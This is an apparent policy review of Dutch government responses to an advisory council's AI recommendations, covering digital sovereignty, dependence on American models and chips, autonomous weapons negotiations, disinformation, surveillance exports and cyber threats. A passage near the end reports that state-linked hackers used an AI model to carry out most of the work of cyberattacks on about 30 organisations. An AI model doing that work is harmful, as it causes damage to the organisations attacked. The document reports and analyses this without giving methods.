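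The model is easier to replace. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a hospital that has a copy can keep using it whatever the developer or its government later decides. A suitable server costs several hundred thousand euros, which a group of hospitals could share. They would have to test the new model before using it on patients' files. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, which matters little for drafting notes. However, many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and some hospitals would not want them. A publicly funded Dutch model is another option. In 2023 the government gave €13.5 million for one, GPT-NL, but the leading companies spend far more on theirs.

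Procurement can do most to reduce a hospital's dependence on suppliers at the application level. The hospital can require software that works with several models and clouds, and the right to export its data in a common format. This takes legal and technical work and may raise the price, because fewer suppliers will bid. Hospitals would have more bargaining power if they bought together. Choosing a Dutch supplier would not be enough, since customers of ChipSoft, the Dutch company that provides patient-record software to most Dutch hospitals, also find it hard to leave.

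### The government's reply and the protection of key firms

In 2022 the Dutch cabinet replied that full digital autonomy was neither feasible nor desirable, because the Netherlands and the EU are part of global supply chains. It chose "open strategic autonomy" instead, which means staying open where possible and acting independently where necessary. The cabinet fully agreed that Europe had to change the balance of power in digital markets and thought this was best done at EU level.

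The hospital example supports the cabinet's position on chips. But the council had asked for control over core facilities in certain sectors, not full autonomy. The cabinet's answer to recommendation 8 relied on EU legislation and on AiNed, a Dutch investment programme for AI, and did not discuss building such facilities or obtaining them through procurement. Elsewhere in the reply, the cabinet promised to give open-source software a firmer place in government purchasing.

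The cabinet did more to protect key companies. It pointed to the Wet Vifo, a law on investments, mergers and takeovers that took effect in June 2023. Buyers of companies that provide vital services or work on sensitive technology must report the deal to the Bureau Toetsing Investeringen, a government office that assesses the risk to national security. In an extreme case, the government can forbid the deal. The law largely carries out the council's advice on takeovers. As for sanctions, the EU has had an "anti-coercion instrument" since the end of 2023, which allows it to retaliate when another country uses trade to force a political decision.

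The Nexperia case shows how hard protection is once a company is in foreign hands. Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen that used to be part of NXP, now belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which bought it too early for the Wet Vifo to apply. In September 2025 the economics minister feared that Nexperia would move technology and production out of Europe, so he used a 1952 law intended for shortages of essential goods to gain the power to block the company's decisions. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's large Chinese factory, carmakers warned that they would run out of parts, and the minister suspended his order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips rather than AI processors, but a similar conflict over more advanced chips could do greater damage.

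### The AIV's advice and the government cloud

By 2025 dependence on American companies had become a more pressing concern. In June the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, 2025) wrote that a few technology companies had become so powerful that they behaved almost like states. Microsoft's market value was about twice Dutch GDP. The companies increasingly owned undersea cables and satellites as well as data, and could threaten to withdraw services during a war. The AIV did not count the US among like-minded partners for the time being, "however much we would like to see it otherwise".

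The AIV recommended that the Netherlands help lead a group of European countries, with France and Germany in particular, to build a European "stack", meaning all the layers on which AI depends, from raw materials and chips to cloud, software and data. It accepted that Europe could only do this gradually. It wanted the government to measure its dependence, publish a plan with a timetable, and act as a "launching customer", a first large buyer that gives a new European supplier a reliable income. This last proposal is more specific than the advice on procurement in "Mission AI", and it addresses the lack of guaranteed customers, a common weakness of European projects, including Gaia-X.

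In its December response, the Dutch government (2025) agreed that procurement could support European alternatives, and said that it had chosen to depend less on a few suppliers and to pool central government's purchasing power. It had set up a European consortium with Germany, France and Italy to fund and support shared digital public goods. Ministries were also analysing risky dependencies, but the government would disclose little about the results because they were sensitive. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weak points, but without a public starting point, parliament cannot easily check whether dependence is falling. The response also gave no timetable or target.

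Cloud policy shows the gap between aims and practice. Since 2022 ministries have been allowed to use commercial clouds under certain conditions. In January 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit warned of a growing risk of disruption from the government's use of foreign clouds, and according to the AIV most government information was on American ones. In March parliament passed a motion asking the government to invite bids for a national government cloud. The AIV thought this made sense for highly sensitive material, such as state secrets, but that only a European cloud would be large enough for the rest. The government's December response did not mention the national cloud.

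Public ownership also avoids a risk of contracting a Dutch company, which is that a foreign company may buy it. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity, the Dutch company that manages the platform for DigiD, the Dutch login for public services. A government can screen such a deal, but it does not have to if it owns the facility. This supports the council's advice to build in-house where necessary, at least for services that the country cannot do without for a day.

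### Access to American chips and models

European countries rely on American companies for advanced AI chips, so their access depends partly on good relations with the US. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups. The Netherlands was one of 18 close partners that could keep buying advanced AI chips almost freely. Only ten of the 27 EU countries were in that group. The others, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, faced limits on their imports, although Poland was a close military ally of the US. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

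The rule never stopped a shipment, and its limits would not have applied to the Netherlands. But it would have divided the EU, through which the Netherlands hoped to gain digital sovereignty, because a shared European computing centre would have faced limits in Poland but not in Groningen. The Netherlands was favoured because of its friendly relations with the United States, which could change the system on its own.

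Access to models turned out to be more vulnerable than access to chips. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. If the hospital's service had used Fable 5, it would have stopped working, whereas a ban on chip exports would have left it running.

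Brookings also describes a subtler form of pressure. In late June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. In August Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter warning partners against also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent European effort. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so the draft is evidence of an idea within the American government, not of a settled policy.

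### The sovereignty goal and the gigafactories

The government sent its international strategy to parliament weeks after the June suspension. One of the three goals in *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* is to strengthen Dutch and European sovereignty in AI, which includes securing access to the most advanced models. The government again says full independence is neither feasible nor desirable. It wants to reduce risky dependencies, encourage open and European language models, and screen foreign investments in sensitive AI. Where Europe lacks capabilities, it wants to work with EU partners to obtain them elsewhere. It also plans to use the Dutch EU presidency in 2029 to strengthen a common European position towards other countries and technology companies.

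This aim is more precise than the digital sovereignty of 2021 because it allows for the possibility that a country needs a foreign product it cannot replace. But the government does not explain how it would secure access. A contract with an American company gives little protection against an order from the American government. European companies could run the models on their own computers, but they would need the developer's consent and possibly an American export licence.

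The strategy presents the Dutch chip industry, most obviously ASML, as a source of diplomatic advantage, but this leverage has serious limits. If the Netherlands withheld ASML's machines, American companies would feel the effects over months or years, whereas Washington can have a model switched off within a day. ASML also relies on American parts, including the light sources for its most advanced machines. Brookings advises against using such positions as threats and argues that mutual dependence should give both sides a reason for restraint. This advice is sensible, but it did not prevent the June order.

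The EU's largest attempt to build its own capacity is its plan for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training and running advanced models. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and private investors are expected to provide at least €20 billion. By comparison, five American companies may together spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI. The Netherlands is building a smaller, publicly funded "AI factory" in Groningen for companies, researchers and public bodies. In December 2025 the Dutch government was still exploring whether to take part in a gigafactory.

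Even if all seven gigafactories go ahead, they will probably need American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. A European gigafactory would be exposed to the same rules when it needed to expand or replace its equipment. Until then, it could run downloadable models for Dutch hospitals and ministries without an American cloud company, provided that the government and other public bodies commit to using the facility.

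## Security: weapons, disinformation and surveillance technology

Recommendation 10 of "Mission AI" covers more than digital sovereignty. Sheikh and colleagues advised the Netherlands to develop the knowledge it needs to defend itself in the AI age, especially against two threats. They called one the "information war", in which states and other groups use data, disinformation and manipulation against a society. The other was the export of "digital dictatorship", authoritarian rule that relies on digital surveillance and control. Apart from strengthening sovereignty, they proposed three actions:

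- find out how states and others use AI in the information war, for example through microtargeting (tailoring messages to profiles of individual people) and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound);
- keep the technologies of digital dictatorship out of the Netherlands, and stop Dutch technology from going to countries that would use it for dictatorial purposes;
- systematically include information threats in the annual Cyber Security Assessment, which the National Coordinator for Terrorism and Security compiles.

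None of these actions concerns weapons, although weapons dominate the public debate on AI and security. The council welcomed efforts to control weapons but wanted the government to consider other security issues too.

### Why the council accepted a military race

The council rejected the race metaphor for the economy but thought it suited military power better, because an army that finds its enemy's tanks faster gains at the enemy's expense. World leaders spoke in similar terms, as when Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that the country leading in AI would rule the world. The council also noted that online hits for "AI arms race" rose from fewer than 300 before 2016 to 50,000 in 2018, though hits do not measure how fast armies were arming.

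Accepting the race metaphor for armies makes it hard to reject for the economy because, as the council itself explained, civilian and military AI share much of their technology. A government that believes there is a military race therefore has reason to treat its commercial AI companies as part of it. American restrictions on chip exports follow this logic. A military race can also leave both sides worse off if each hurries unreliable weapons into service.

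### What makes a weapon autonomous, and why a ban is difficult

Some weapons already attack without asking permission. Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radar systems and destroys them, and at least 30 countries had defences that could intercept incoming missiles automatically. To explain why governments struggle to define such weapons, the council used three dimensions of autonomy from the American defence analyst Paul Scharre:

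- **The task.** A weapon may navigate by itself but leave the firing to a person.
- **The human role.** A person may have to approve the next step ("in the loop"), may supervise and be able to intervene ("on the loop"), or may have no part in the decision ("out of the loop").
- **The level of intelligence.** A landmine explodes without human involvement, but few people would call it autonomous because it only reacts to a footstep. An autonomous system works out for itself how to reach a goal.

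One obstacle to a ban was the difficulty of defining which systems it should cover. Many people would allow purely defensive systems, but it is unclear whether a system that shoots down a missile and then fires at the launch site is still defensive. Another obstacle was dual use, as civilian products rely on the same technology. A drone that recognises a customer's face and delivers a package works almost exactly like one that recognises a person and shoots.

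The council also doubted that the military powers would agree to a complete ban. No powerful country had supported one by the time of its report. The supporters included Ecuador, Ghana and Costa Rica, and the council thought most of them feared what stronger countries might do. Scharre had observed that states sometimes use weapons that a treaty forbids and sometimes hold back from using weapons that no treaty covers. Much depends on whether they expect the enemy to respond in kind. Restraint is also more likely if others can see a violation, but a drone may look the same whether a person or its software chooses the target.

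### The UN talks under a Dutch chair

In 2022 the Dutch cabinet wanted human judgement to remain part of the use of every weapon, but it did not seek a complete ban on autonomous weapons, which it called indispensable for defending the kingdom and allied territory. From 2024 to 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus and works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers.

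The group made some progress on the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes technical debates that September over what counts as such a weapon and over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At the same session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defined such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The definition covers the weapon's task and the human role, but not how intelligent the machine must be. The agreement was conditional because the states had decided that nothing was final until they agreed on everything.

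The unwilling military powers were a greater obstacle. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if states waited (Al-Monitor, 2026). Supporters of new rules argued that the laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines, which could leave nobody accountable for an unlawful attack. Countries including Russia and the US considered existing law sufficient. On 5 September the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus in the expert group (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). He called this an important step, while campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

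A conference of the treaty's members in November had to decide what to do next. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night in detail from the viewpoint of a supporter of binding rules. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both. By half past three, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions". They now have two years to draft an instrument that may or may not be binding, and any country can block it.

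The council's pessimism about the military powers was justified. A Dutch chair could improve the text and keep 128 states talking, but could not give Russia or the US a reason to accept limits. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it. This supports Scharre's point about reciprocity. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure.

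### Other military uses and REAIM

The council thought the debate about weapons drew attention away from AI that helps people make decisions. Armies can use it to search surveillance images, detect unusual patterns and react faster. The council warned that such systems may make errors on unfamiliar inputs, and that an enemy could subtly alter data so that a hospital looks like a military building.

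The war in Gaza has made this warning more important. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes approved a target within seconds. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target. If the magazine is right, the system strongly influenced who died, yet it would fall outside the UN's draft definition because a person approved each attack.

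The Netherlands has done more on military AI than on most of the council's other concerns. In 2023 it started REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, and in 2024 it introduced the first UN resolution on the subject. At the first summit, in The Hague, about 60 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action. Support has since shrunk, and at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, with the US and China not among them. In *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the government promises to continue with REAIM and to start researching the conditions for responsible military AI with other countries, defence institutes and companies.

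### The information war

States and armed groups have always used propaganda, but the council argued that social media let them reach people abroad directly and that AI let them tailor the message. It described how the terrorist organisation IS recruited members and spread confusion online while it fought in Iraq and Syria, and how Russia tried to influence the 2016 American election. It also cited Oxford researchers who counted 28 countries running disinformation campaigns in 2017 and 70 in 2020.

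The Oxford researchers counted 70 countries in 2019 and 81 in 2020, so the council understated the trend. But the figures are weak evidence about AI or foreign attacks, because they include governments and political parties that manipulated opinion in their own countries, often with paid commentators and simple fake accounts. Part of the increase may also be due to researchers getting better at finding such campaigns.

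The council feared that AI would make disinformation much worse. It cited the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya, who predicted an "infocalypse" in which deepfakes, convincing chatbots and other forms of manipulation would make it almost impossible to tell real from fake. People might believe the fakes or stop trusting any news.

### Did the fears about deepfakes come true?

The elections of 2024 were the first large test of deepfakes, which had less effect than many people expected. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 cases of AI-generated disinformation that spread widely during the British general election and 11 during the European and French elections. They found no evidence that these changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

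One explanation is that propagandists did not need deepfakes. A real photograph with a false caption is easy to produce, and people who want to believe a story rarely demand good evidence. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The campaign reportedly used networks of accounts and paid influencers rather than convincing fake videos. The case supports the council's concern about the information war but not its emphasis on deepfakes.

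There is also a good case that the council was right to worry, because researchers can count only the fakes they recognise, and fake video has become cheaper and more realistic since 2024. The clearest harm so far has been to individuals. The council gave the example of an Indian journalist critical of the government, whom opponents inserted into a pornographic video. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed that two members of parliament for the PVV were behind a Facebook page with AI-generated images of their opponent Frans Timmermans. The party's leader, Geert Wilders, apologised.

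Chatbots may be more dangerous to democracy than deepfakes, but the council mentioned them only briefly. In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in *Science* in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with language models. The models changed many opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot before elections in the US, Canada and Poland had a larger effect on voters than video advertisements usually do. But the participants had agreed to take part, and a foreign government would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

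### Digital dictatorship in China and Russia

The council argued that AI could strengthen dictators by making surveillance cheap, although many people once expected digital technology to weaken them. The East German secret police, the Stasi, needed a huge network of informants to watch only part of the population. Algorithms can search far more data, and a government can build on technology that companies have already developed for commercial use.

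China had the most advanced surveillance system, which combined cameras and facial recognition with older methods, such as officials who collect information on their part of a neighbourhood. Control was most extreme in Xinjiang, where the authorities forced Uyghurs to install an app that gave the police access to their phones. Chinese companies sold related technology abroad, including cameras with facial recognition for the Malaysian police and a national identity card system for Venezuela. They also tried to influence surveillance standards.

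Russia relied more on law, intimidation and specific equipment. Under a system called SORM, internet providers there had to install a device that let the security services copy all traffic. Several former Soviet republics, including Belarus and Kazakhstan, used it too. It was cheaper than the Chinese technology and so might suit poorer governments, but it offered less complete control. In their propaganda, Chinese commentators mainly spread positive messages about China, whereas Russia spread negative news in countries where it wanted to create division.

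SORM copies data and does not need AI, so the Russian case is partly about older surveillance technology. But Moscow had more than 100,000 cameras linked to facial recognition software, and later evidence confirms that the authorities used such technology against critics. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a peaceful protester. The police had apparently used facial recognition to identify him from pictures online and find him in the Moscow metro.

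Companies from democracies sold surveillance technology alongside Chinese and Russian ones. In an index of AI surveillance, the American political scientist Steven Feldstein found that at least 75 countries used it. Chinese companies were the most important suppliers, but Cisco and IBM from the US, Thales from France, NEC from Japan and Bosch from Germany also supplied it. Many of the 75 countries were democracies, and Feldstein counted any use of the technology, whether or not it was abusive, so the index does not show how many governments had become digital dictatorships.

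In 2020 Amnesty International reported that Noldus Information Technology, a Dutch company in Wageningen, had supplied its FaceReader software to China's Ministry of Public Security. According to Amnesty, the ministry made heavy use of biometric data for mass surveillance. FaceReader analyses facial expressions but does not identify people, and psychologists use it in research. The sale does not show that the ministry used the software for repression.

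### Controls on exports and imports

The Dutch cabinet responded to the council's advice on exports by describing existing controls. Companies need a licence to export military goods and many dual-use goods. The government can also require a licence for cyber-surveillance software that is not on the usual lists if there is a clear indication that it contributes to human rights violations.

This power might not have stopped the sale to the Chinese ministry. The EU's export rules, which changed in September 2021, define cyber-surveillance products as those specially designed for covert surveillance. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines accepted that emotion recognition software could qualify in some circumstances, but a product for psychologists could easily fall outside the definition. The government would also need to know the buyer's plans before the sale, and a police ministry is unlikely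 to disclose them.

When discussing imports, the cabinet focused on investment screening and making officials more aware of risks. Screening can stop a Chinese company from buying a Dutch camera maker. The council was more concerned about cases like a Dutch municipality buying Chinese cameras, which screening does not prevent. The EU's AI Act has since gone further by banning social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places, wherever the system comes from. But the act does not stop European companies from selling banned systems abroad.

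The 2026 strategy again promises export controls on dual-use AI and says the government will try to keep valuable knowledge from leaking abroad. The Netherlands will also explore with like-minded countries how to establish international oversight of powerful computing facilities. One of the strategy's general aims is to counter AI-driven oppression by autocratic regimes, but the action line on export control does not mention surveillance technology. A wider licence requirement for sales to foreign police and security services would address the Noldus case more directly. But it would also burden companies that sell harmless products, so the government would have to limit it to certain buyers or countries.

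### Threat assessments and AI-run cyberattacks

The cabinet was least accommodating about the annual Cyber Security Assessment. It explained that the assessment concentrates on cyber incidents and covers disinformation only when it accompanies such an incident. The two intelligence services and the national coordinator produce a separate assessment of threats from foreign states, which includes disinformation where relevant. Officials write both assessments without political direction, so the cabinet was reluctant to make promises about their content.

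Politicians should not tell intelligence services what to conclude, but the council had asked only for a subject to be covered. The cabinet could also have commissioned a separate study, as the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) itself later did with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. That study, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), describes three possible futures over the next three to five years, which differ in how much access the Netherlands has to advanced AI and how far AI spreads through daily life.

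In the first scenario, anyone can download powerful models. Unknown attackers send drones against five container ships in the port of Rotterdam, and various groups spread deepfakes before the European elections of 2029. In the second, AI agents produce personalised propaganda faster than people can moderate it. In the third, Europe depends entirely on American or Chinese systems. Such scenarios help officials prepare for events they might not otherwise consider, but they are not forecasts and cannot confirm the council's fears. They do correct its emphasis on states, because Gomes and colleagues expect terrorists, criminals and activists to gain capabilities that once belonged to governments. This would result from the same spread of AI that the council had stressed for the economy.

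The council gave little space to AI that carries out cyberattacks. It discussed damaging cyberattacks, such as the 2017 attack on Ukraine that also disrupted the port of Rotterdam, but presented AI mostly as a way to detect them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The hackers chose the targets and made a few important decisions, while the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing code and sorting stolen data. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. The model also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, but newer models are much more capable.

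The assessment's focus on cyber incidents, which the council considered too narrow, therefore looks more justified now than the council might have expected. The 2026 strategy lists advanced cyberattacks first among AI-driven threats, ahead of disinformation and foreign influence. The government wants to work with other countries to detect and limit these threats, and to agree on transparency and crisis response. It also acknowledges that the Netherlands must use AI effectively to defend itself. The best models for that purpose are American, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could make some of them unavailable to its allies.
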